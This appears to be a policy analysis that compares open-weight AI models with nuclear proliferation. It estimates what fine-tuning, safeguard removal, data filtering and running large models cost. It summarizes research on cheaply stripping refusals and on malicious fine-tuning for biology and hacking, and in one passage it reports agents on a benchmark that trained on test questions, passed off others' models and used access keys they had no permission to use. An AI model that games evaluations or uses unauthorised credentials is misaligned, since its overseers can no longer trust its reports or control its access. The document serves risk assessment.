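| Libya, to 2003 | Bought, with parts missing | None for a weapon | Few people able to use the purchases | Gave up the programme |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Its own, after years of work | Already in the country | Experienced scientists in a divided state | War interrupted the effort |
| South Africa, to 1989 | Its own, and simple | Made at home | Arms company and nuclear industry | Six weapons, later dismantled |
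| Pakistan, from 1982 | Reportedly a gift | Reportedly a gift, enough for two bombs | A programme already under way | Little time saved |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly as all four are states. Still, the two that had money or gifts but not yet the necessary experience gained less from them than one would expect, while South Africa, which had the experience, needed only a warehouse. Inspectors concentrate on the earlier stages because those are easier to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large installations or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work can take place in small laboratories that are difficult to observe.

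### Skills that the documents leave out

The best-known explanation for why plans are not enough comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making these weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense "uninvent" the bomb, even with every document still in the archive. Anyone who wanted one later would have to go through something like inventing it again.

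The two sociologists base their case partly on how badly the first builders misjudged the work. In a summary published in The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

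Dennis adds evidence from later decades. American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 such designers. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in 1952, the staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly.

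There are good reasons not to read too much into this. Dennis says the Livermore designers were trying to make something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, which is harder than copying. The ten-year apprenticeship produced people who could refine some of the most advanced weapons in the world, and a group that wants one crude bomb doesn't need that expertise. The Nth Country physicists got as far as a workable design without any apprenticeship. The thousands of people at Los Alamos were also doing the work for the first time.

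Another objection is that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, laboratories needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, manufacturers built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy and learn to use. Machines can probably now do some of the work that the bomb's first builders had to learn to do by hand, although a buyer still needs people who can tell when a machine has gone wrong.

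States can also rebuild missing skills by trial and error. The Soviet Union had plans of an American bomb from a spy and still took four years to build its own, a little longer than the Manhattan Project. Much of that time went into creating a nuclear industry, so the four years don't measure the last step alone. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and makes it fail more often in its early stages, but probably doesn't stop it. That also seems the fairest reading of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, which supports their claim that later builders have to reinvent a good deal but gives little reason to expect determined and capable ones to fail.

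If a lack of skill only causes delay, scarce material is ultimately the most important barrier. In *Open-Source Nukes*, Muth goes as far as recommending the publication of basic weapon designs, a position he admits few people share, but he still wants the material strictly guarded.

### What the comparison predicts for AI

If published weights are like a finished weapon design supplied with its fissile material, the nuclear record suggests that the remaining work is far smaller than what the developer has already done, but still requires several capable people, some money, and months or years of organized effort. A crude result might take two to about a dozen people. A dependable result that the recipient can repeat would take more people and some institutional support.

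Recipients would probably also differ greatly in what they gain from an open-weight model, depending on their adoption capacity. A state or company that already does similar work would be in South Africa's position and need little more than a workshop. One with money but no competent staff would be in Libya's position. A violent group would face the problem Moore describes of finding a few good people and keeping them working together. First attempts would probably often fail. They would also be hard for outsiders to detect, because adapting a published model may not require the conspicuous data center needed to train a large one.

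The equivalent steps may well be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons, for two reasons. The first is that people can practice on the real thing. A group with only enough uranium for one bomb can't risk ruining it, but someone with a copy of the weights can fail and start again from the original file, though each attempt takes computing time. Since people acquire tacit knowledge by practice, these repeated attempts should shorten the delay.

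The second reason is that a model's weights don't fit the distinction MacKenzie and Spinardi draw between explicit and tacit knowledge. As quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, so that a document or a computer file can carry it. Tacit knowledge can't effectively travel without people. Anyone can copy a file of weights, even though nobody can put most of what it encodes into words. If a model has learned some of what an experienced colleague would teach, publishing its weights passes on part of that experience.

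Allison and Herzog expect this to matter for nuclear weapons themselves. They argue that language models may guide less experienced people through work that used to require specialists, and that in the worst case the best systems could rival whole design teams within a few years. They also cite the political scientist Montgomery, however, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it, much as hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the Ukrainian army's drone operations. Their reply is convincing about operating the software but less so about the hands-on part of weapons work, since someone skilled at using a model may still be unable to machine metal or run a laboratory.

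AI could be harder in another respect, because a fraud scheme, a hacking campaign or a tax office that runs on it needs people every day to notice when the model is wrong and repair whatever breaks. The builders of a bomb can disband once it is finished. Maintaining a nuclear arsenal also takes continuing work, which Dennis says costs states millions or even billions of dollars a year, but the estimates of two to a dozen people don't include it. Those estimates should therefore apply better to a single harmful act committed with a model's help than to any lasting use of a model.

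## Experiments on what fine-tuning costs and what it adds

Fine-tuning a downloaded model is the nearest equivalent to building a bomb when a group already has the design and the uranium. Nobody can openly test how hard it is to build the bomb, but researchers have tested fine-tuning many times since 2023. The money and work required depend on what the recipient wants. Making a model answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse costs almost nothing. Making it better at a hard task can cost a million dollars or more and still achieve little. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the model takes little computing, but the recipient has to find the missing material.

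### How LoRA works

A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers, and full fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA leaves the matrix unchanged and trains a correction to add to it. The correction is the same size as the matrix, but the software produces it by multiplying two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Each thin matrix holds 131,072 numbers, so the user trains about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million.

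The 16 in this example is the rank. Every column of the correction is a weighted sum of the same 16 columns, which limits how complex the correction can be. Doubling the rank allows a more varied correction but also doubles how many numbers must be trained.

LoRA mostly saves memory. Training software has to keep several extra values for every number it adjusts, and with LoRA it needs them only for the 0.4%. LoRA saves much less computation, because each training example still has to pass through the whole model. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, cites a Hugging Face test in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the computation. He adds that LoRA is unsuitable for teaching a model a very large body of new text, because the correction is too small to hold it.

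### What a fine-tuning job costs

Several companies now sell fine-tuning as a service, so users don't have to own or manage any chips. One is Tinker, from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that users control the training method while Tinker's software manages the many chips it runs on. In its *Tinker* announcement of December 2025, the company opened the service to anyone who signs up and added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking to the available models.

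Since 17 July 2026, according to Huynh, Tinker has charged $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and $4.84 to train Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2. A small job uses about 50 million tokens, enough for the model to go through 10,000 to 15,000 examples a few times. Together AI, a competitor, charges $0.48 per million tokens to apply LoRA to a model of up to 16 billion parameters, and often $6 to $25 for Kimi, DeepSeek and other large models, according to Spheron, another vendor.

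| Model and method | Price per million tokens | Job of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA with the user's own code on a rented chip | $0.09 | about $5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA on Tinker | $0.44 | $22 |
| Any model up to 16 billion parameters, full fine-tuning at Together AI | $1.20 | $60 |
| gpt-oss-120b, LoRA on Tinker | $0.74 | $37 |
| Kimi K2.6, LoRA on Tinker | $4.84 | $242 |
| Kimi, DeepSeek and similar, LoRA at Together AI | often $6 to $25 | $300 to $1,250 |

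The $5 figure is a little optimistic, because it assumes that the user already has working code and keeps the chip busy all the time. Huynh also works for Beam, which rents out chips. But even the highest price in the table is a tiny fraction of the $100 million or more it takes to train a large model. Kimi K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2, so adapting it would probably cost several times as much, which a small business could still afford.

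These prices cover only the computing. Together AI charges by the number of tokens processed in training and evaluation (*Fine-Tuning Pricing*, 2025), and the customer has to supply the examples. Someone has to collect or write them and judge their quality, which may take an afternoon for a simple purpose. Huynh mentions a published tutorial that used roughly $25 of credit for 7,244 examples and about three hours of training, including failed runs. Reinforcement learning costs more because the customer also pays for the many attempts the model has to generate at each task.

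A company that sells fine-tuning could check what its customers upload and turn some of them away. But Tinker's customers can export the finished correction and run it elsewhere, and people who want to avoid scrutiny can train a small model on a rented chip or their own machine. To train and use a trillion-parameter model, they would need many linked chips and someone able to run them.

### Making a model willing

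Many research teams have removed trained refusals from open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews many attempts to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning, and reports that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undid them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after a handful of examples. At the prices above, a few hundred steps cost a few dollars for a small model.

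Fine-tuning can even remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, and found that it quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on unrelated text. They quote an explanation other researchers proposed in 2023, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, which further fine-tuning easily removes.

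Removing a model's refusals doesn't have to make it less capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss on unsafe requests to near zero while keeping its scores on graduate-level science questions. They note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

Hinton's premise that the work remaining after publication is easy therefore holds for removing refusals. Trained refusals may still discourage casual users, but they don't stop anyone prepared to spend a few dollars or look for an altered copy. However, removing refusals adds no knowledge to the model, so the harm it can do still depends on the developer's original training.

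### Making a model more able

It is harder to find out how much capability a malicious group could add to a model by training it further. OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt in 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The researchers imagined an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had technical experts, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They did not publish the resulting models.

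For biology, the team removed the refusals and then trained the model on biology problems with access to a web browser. They tested it on four sets of questions covering tacit laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written protocols, experiments that had gone wrong, and long written answers about biological threats. They mainly compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge questions and did worse on the other three sets. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

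The team also compared the fine-tuned model with the best open-weight models of the time. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in protocols. On the long answers, the differences between it and the three open models were within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead at explaining failed experiments, but so was the original gpt-oss, so the malicious training doesn't account for the lead. In SecureBio's tests, it was three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model that also had a browser. The team didn't give the competing models the same malicious training, so gpt-oss's true lead was probably smaller.

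Some of the improvement in biology came only from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below strong human experts' 54% at finding mistakes in protocols, although the team had created training data specifically to correct that weakness.

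The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a small system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text, then tested it on professional-level puzzles held back from training. The score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a sequence of steps, every model scored zero without hints. None of the other techniques the team tried added more than four percentage points.

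The team estimated that gpt-oss would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles at least once if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts could be practical for someone privately searching published software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert its owner.

Wallace and colleagues think the training did so little for hacking because the two things that helped in biology didn't help here. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing produced something useful in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output, or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so further training on puzzles could improve little.

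The attackers in this experiment had a leading laboratory's own training system, so the results give an approximate upper limit on what weaker actors could have added to gpt-oss at the time. That limit could be somewhat too low. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and incomplete, that their supporting software was simple, and that they did not try to put back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hope for a reassuring answer, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

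When a developer has already trained a model extensively, recipients seem to get most of its ability with the download and can add only a little. They have less work to do than Hinton's comparison implies, but intent alone won't let them turn a weak model into a dangerous one. The danger depends mainly on how capable a model the developer publishes. Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers compare each new model only with those already available, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. The same objection applies to the marginal-risk test that NTIA recommended in 2024.

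gpt-oss is also no longer a good guide to what is available. A ceiling measured on a model of 2025 says nothing about Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, which start from a much higher level.

### Restoring what the developer left out

If refusals are easy to remove and the model's underlying knowledge is what matters, a developer can try to train a model without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The team trained one model on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions of it.

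The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This removed 8 to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Every filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, leaving out those that a model could guess from the answers alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%, while guessing would get 25%. On a harder version, in which the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 24%, no better than guessing. The average score on tests of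 general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, at 56.1% without the filter and 55.5% with it.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted this throughout the experiment, which ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

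The difference is less impressive in money terms. The attempt took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and at Tinker's rate for a model of similar size, 305 million tokens would cost about $134. O'Brien and colleagues say that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They expect data to be the scarce resource. The documents and questions they borrowed for the experiment had cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble because only experts can write or recognize it.

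If they are right, filtering makes the recipient depend on specialists again, as a gap in a set of weapon plans would. A state with its own biology laboratories has them, while a violent group usually doesn't, so filtering should hinder the group more. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much expert effort a useful data set would take, and no experiment described here measures it.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user puts into the prompt. The filtered models did well on the questions when the team gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for experts but less so for beginners,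 who may need someone to explain the document and relate it to others.

The experiment also used small, fairly weak models that could not hold a conversation, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some idea of how size affects filtering. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest model filtered this way was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30.

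That factor of 7,000 measures how much knowledge the filtered model lacked, and a recipient would not need 7,000 times as much computing to restore it. When Rathi and Radford tested fine-tuning directly, their filter was ten times as resistant to it as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. This improvement is useful, but it adds little protection when fine-tuning costs only a few dollars.

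*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for specialized models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Its experiments left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering again hurt the larger models more, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance almost completely, though this took more computing for larger models. The effect of filtering thus seems to last only as long as the recipient can't obtain the removed data.

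Developers may be able to do better than just leaving material out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also pushed medical knowledge out of the model at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The attacker would have to spend more money and, more importantly, collect much more suitable text. No developer of a large open-weight model is known to have used the method.

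Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training appears to achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out the most hazardous material and cut several biology data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full sets, and found no clear difference in biology.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

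Moonshot made the most prominent recent attempt to withhold an ability from a very large open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin, cutting the hacking data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the model could still do most of the tasks, and its predecessor had scored only 33%.

The effect may be modest partly because Moonshot acted only after pretraining, when it could not change what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start, so their result is not evidence that Moonshot's cut will withstand fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a collection of hacking exercises might recover the missing ten points, and such exercises are much easier to find than expert material on pathogens.

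Filtering training data may also work poorly against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, patience and skill with tools, as the gpt-oss failures showed. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the model less useful to the programmers it is meant for.

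The rise from 33% also qualifies the conclusion from gpt-oss. Later training must have produced most of that rise, so further training can add a great deal when done on Moonshot's scale. An attacker with a million dollars and a few hundred puzzles would be training on a much smaller scale.

### Can AI agents do the fine-tuning?

All of these experiments relied on people who knew how to train models. A recipient may not need such people if an AI agent can do the work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can. An agent was given a small base model that had only been through pretraining, one Nvidia H100 chip, an internet connection and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as one of school mathematics, programming or health advice. It received no starter code, training data or human help.

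The test covers four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the combined score a measure of broad skill in post-training. This is the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Renting the chip costs up to about $30 per attempt. Rank and colleagues describe one run in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched for data, wrote a training program, ran out of time on its first attempt, reduced the job and tried again. It raised a model's programming score from 0 to 37% in just over nine hours. Running Claude itself cost $4.62.

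In March 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own fine-tuned versions. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without fine-tuning them, raised their score to 18.1%, which matches much of the agents' gain. Part of what the agents taught the models was probably just how to lay out an answer.

The agents did better on narrow targets. One of them trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for function calling, which means writing correct instructions to other programs. The resulting model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had to train for only this task, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many. But this run was exceptionally good. Across all models and attempts, the same agent averaged 31% at function calling, and its results varied enormously.

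Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* reports results from November 2026 for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, including results for an agent that runs on an open-weight model.

| Model running the agent | Average | Function calling | School mathematics | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model as it was) | 4.5% | 0% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 76.4% | 34.9% |
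| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 27.5% |
| None (developer's finished version) | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 29.6% |

According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), the best of these agents scored about four-fifths as high as the finished version, while the best agent in March scored less than half as high. The comparison is loose because the March figure is an average over all four base models. Stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol have come out since the summer, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

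Kimi K3 did about as well overall as Claude Opus 4.8, and better than Qwen's own developers on health advice, but it failed completely at function calling. A user who relied on K3 would have to notice such a failure and know what to do about it. The result matters most for people who want to avoid scrutiny, because no company can monitor or cut off a group that runs K3 itself, although few groups could afford the hardware.

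Several teams are trying to make agents better at fine-tuning. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists methods that have raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent's work more structure, such as a record of which data it has already tried. RSI-Dojo instead generates many practice tasks so that developers can train the skill of fine-tuning directly into a model. If this works, a future open-weight model could come with much of the expertise needed to adapt it.

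Agents sometimes cheat, which limits what a novice could get from one at present. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions, submitting somebody else's finished model as their own work, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. The researchers used another AI model to look for cheating and gave no credit to the agents that cheated. A user with no experience of machine learning might believe the reported score.

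The other limit is that PostTrainBench supplies a numerical target. Agents are good at trying something, checking the score and trying again, but most real purposes have no ready-made test. Someone who wants a model to write persuasive messages in a minority language, or to help with a laboratory procedure, has to work out what a good answer looks like and find people who can judge it. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* recommends that customers who want a model for a specific task start from one its developer has already finished and fine-tune it on "your own data or environment". Agents are taking over the training, but the customer still has to provide the data and know when the result is good enough.

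## The hardware and staff needed to run a large open model

A recipient of Kimi K3, whether they fine-tune it or use it as published, still needs a machine with enough memory to load it. For the largest models, publishing the weights helps recipients least with this step.

### Memory, price and power

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about four bits each. A byte is eight bits, so the weights should take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains, is that each small block of weights has an extra number that all the weights in the block share. Moonshot also stores some of the weights at 16 bits.

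Most models are trained at 16 bits per weight and get somewhat worse when a user compresses them to four. Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that Moonshot rounded K3's weights to four bits during training, so the model learned to work at that precision. He estimates that one user needs another 60 to 75 gigabytes of memory for the record of the conversation, intermediate results and the software, which brings the total to a little over 1.6 terabytes.

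All of this has to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. The practical minimum is eight of Nvidia's B300s. Six would have enough memory in total, at 288 gigabytes each, but according to Dugan, the software divides each layer of the model evenly among two, four or eight chips, and cloud companies rent these chips singly or in eights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes for vLLM, a free program for serving models, says K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight B300s. The slightly older B200 has less memory, so a user needs 16.

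Nvidia publishes no list price for such a server. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, puts the price at $550,000 to $650,000 in 2026, and the system builder Exxact has listed one at $413,237. The British retailer Scan lists the *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* for pre-order at £540,000, with no delivery date.

Rents vary much more. On 28 November 2026 a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight would cost $87 an hour, or about $63,000 for a month of continuous use. The lowest offer in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which compares more than 35 providers, is $3.51, or about $20,000 a month for eight. Offers this low often come with conditions, such as the provider's right to take the chip back at short notice. At the higher rent, buying a server pays off in under a year, not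 counting electricity and staff.

NVIDIA says the server draws 14 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,500 a month, which is little compared with the rent. However, an ordinary office socket supplies only two or three kilowatts, and Exxact ships its version with twelve power cables. The room also needs enough cooling to remove the server's heat.

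Eight chips are enough to run a private copy. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more is for a public service, and the hosting company Northflank says Moonshot has published no minimum. Eight B300 servers, with 64 chips in total, would cost around $5 million. A single rack of Nvidia's newest generation, with 72 linked chips, costs up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

Fine-tuning K3 on one's own machines also takes more hardware than the minimum needed to run it. Dugan says that the four-bit format is only for running the model and that further training needs higher precision. At 16 bits, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes of memory, which requires three B300 servers.

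### What fits on a workstation

A small model needs much less hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters. At six bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on one professional graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, a draft analysis of open models, estimates that a suitable machine costs $15,000 to $20,000. It also reports that most models of up to 32 billion parameters can be compressed to run on a single modest data-center card, which rents for about $500 a month.

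| Setup | Purchase | Rent per hour | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 for many users, 64 B300s | $4.4 to $5.2 million | $225 to $694 | 112 kW |
| Kimi K3, minimum of 8 B300s | $550,000 to $650,000 | $28 to $87 | 14 kW |
| DeepSeek V3.2, compressed | $150,000 to $200,000 | $20 | several kW |
| Qwen3 Next, compressed | $15,000 to $20,000 | $2.50 | about 1 kW |

The cheaper machine runs a much weaker model. According to the draft, Qwen3 Next beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models of 2025, and DeepSeek V3.2 was about as good as GPT-5's chat version. K3 came close to the best closed models of July 2026. A buyer who can afford only the workstation therefore gives up roughly a year of progress, though newer small models will have narrowed that gap.

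How much capability is lost by using a smaller model depends on the task. According to the draft, a Tencent model with 7 billion parameters matches Gemini 3 Pro at translation, and a model with only 1.5 billion beat Claude Opus 4 on selected mathematics and programming problems. Someone with one narrow purpose may therefore lose nothing by using a small model. The loss is probably greatest on long tasks with many dependent steps, since even a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on a long simulated attack than its results on short hacking tasks would suggest.

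K3 itself might run on a cheaper machine if speed doesn't matter. A user on Moonshot AI's discussion page wondered about running a further compressed version on a workstation with a terabyte of ordinary memory and two graphics cards, but gave no measurements. Ordinary memory passes weights to the processor far more slowly than graphics card memory does, so such a machine might suit someone who can wait overnight for a few answers, but it would be of little use for running agents.

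### One user and many agents

Renting a server to run K3 is poor value for a single user. Dugan estimates that a heavy user consumes about 50 million tokens a month, which cost at most $750 through a hosted service. The cheapest suitable server he found, with eight AMD chips, cost $27,800 a month, nearly 40 times as much. But that server could handle at least 40 very long requests at once, or about 600 short ones. Renting it starts to make sense at about 40 heavy users, which could be 40 agents directed by one person.

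One attempt at a government hacking test is a convenient unit for measuring what agents cost. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network and stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, or several hundred long books' worth of text. The model writes only a small part of that text. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and hosts charge little for text that the model has recently processed. For K3, Dugan gives prices of $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million read, and $0.30 per million reread.

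A run is therefore far cheaper than its length suggests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so the true costs may differ. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces a widely repeated figure of $12,500 per run to a commentator who had priced every token at the output rate of a much more expensive model.

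AISI gives no price for K3. Moonshot charges 60% of what Anthropic charges for Opus 4.6, for both reading and writing, so a K3 run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $51.

To compare that with a private server, we need to know how long a run takes and how much runs slow each other down. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the best Opus 4.6 run took about ten hours. For the slowdown, there are measurements from a user who ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's older H200 chips and posted the results on Moonshot AI's discussion page. A single request produced 16.8 tokens a second. With 54 requests at once, the machines produced 147 a second in total, nearly nine times as much, but each request ran at about a sixth of its former speed. If K3 also takes ten hours alone and a B300 server slows down in the same proportion, the costs are roughly these:

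| Runs of 100 million tokens | Hosted, at about $51 each | Rented server with 8 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51 | $280 to $870 |
| 54 at once, over two and a half days | $2,800 | $1,700 to $5,400 |
| About 640, over a month | $32,000 | $20,000 to $63,000 |

These are rough estimates, and a skilled team would do better. vLLM's developers report more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip, using newer chips and many more simultaneous requests. Still, the table shows that a private copy costs about as much as a hosted one if its owner keeps it busy, and several times as much otherwise. For most users, the reason to run K3 privately must therefore be secrecy or control rather than price.

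The low price per run matters because more tokens and repeated attempts can make up for a lack of skill. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, and Crosley calculates that a model with that success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts. The ten further attempts would cost around $500. But his calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the target never changes, whereas a real company's staff might notice the first failure and fix the vulnerability.

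### Who installs and maintains it

Free software already does much of the skilled work of serving K3. Moonshot showed the vLLM developers K3's design before the release. The company Inferact then integrated the model, Nvidia and AMD contributed work for their own chips, and cloud companies including Alibaba Cloud and Baseten took part. An outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, sped up one of Moonshot's routines, and the vLLM team adopted the improvement within a day. Operators can now install a ready-made package and start the model with a short command.

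The package works best on the hardware its makers designed it for. The user with the 16 H200s first tried vLLM and found that it loaded about 130 gigabytes onto each chip instead of the expected 98, leaving too little memory for computation. Doubling the number of chips hardly changed the amount loaded onto each one, so the user concluded that the program was copying part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it. The user switched to SGLang, another free program, and then had to fix two faults in the cluster. The servers' network ports had different names, and 16 processes were overwriting one another's temporary files. After that, K3 started in 13 minutes.

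The report's author describes the two starting scripts as "generated", which suggests that an AI model wrote them. The report is in the first person, so one person can apparently do the installation within days of a release. But this person already had a working cluster on a commercial cloud and knew what a wrong memory figure implied. A newcomer would probably have given up or bought more chips, although an AI agent might have found the same faults.

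A running model still needs staff to maintain it. vLLM's developers warn that Moonshot AI's K3 occasionally formats a request to another program in a way vLLM can't read, and the request is lost. They advise checking every such request and retrying when one comes back empty. They also note that bad test scores are more often caused by answers being cut off than by wrong answers. K3's setup guide still labels its configurations "pre-release" and specifies which drivers the server must have, and each update can break something that worked before.

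A private copy probably needs one or two capable engineers, and a dependable service perhaps eight to twelve people. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. The operator also needs someone to control who may use the system and what its agents can access, and programmers to connect it to the organization's data. The prompts, documents and agents' passwords need guarding, though the model itself doesn't because it is public. A bank or a ministry may already employ staff with these skills. An armed group would have to recruit people it could trust with everything it typed into the system.

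### What a hosting company takes over

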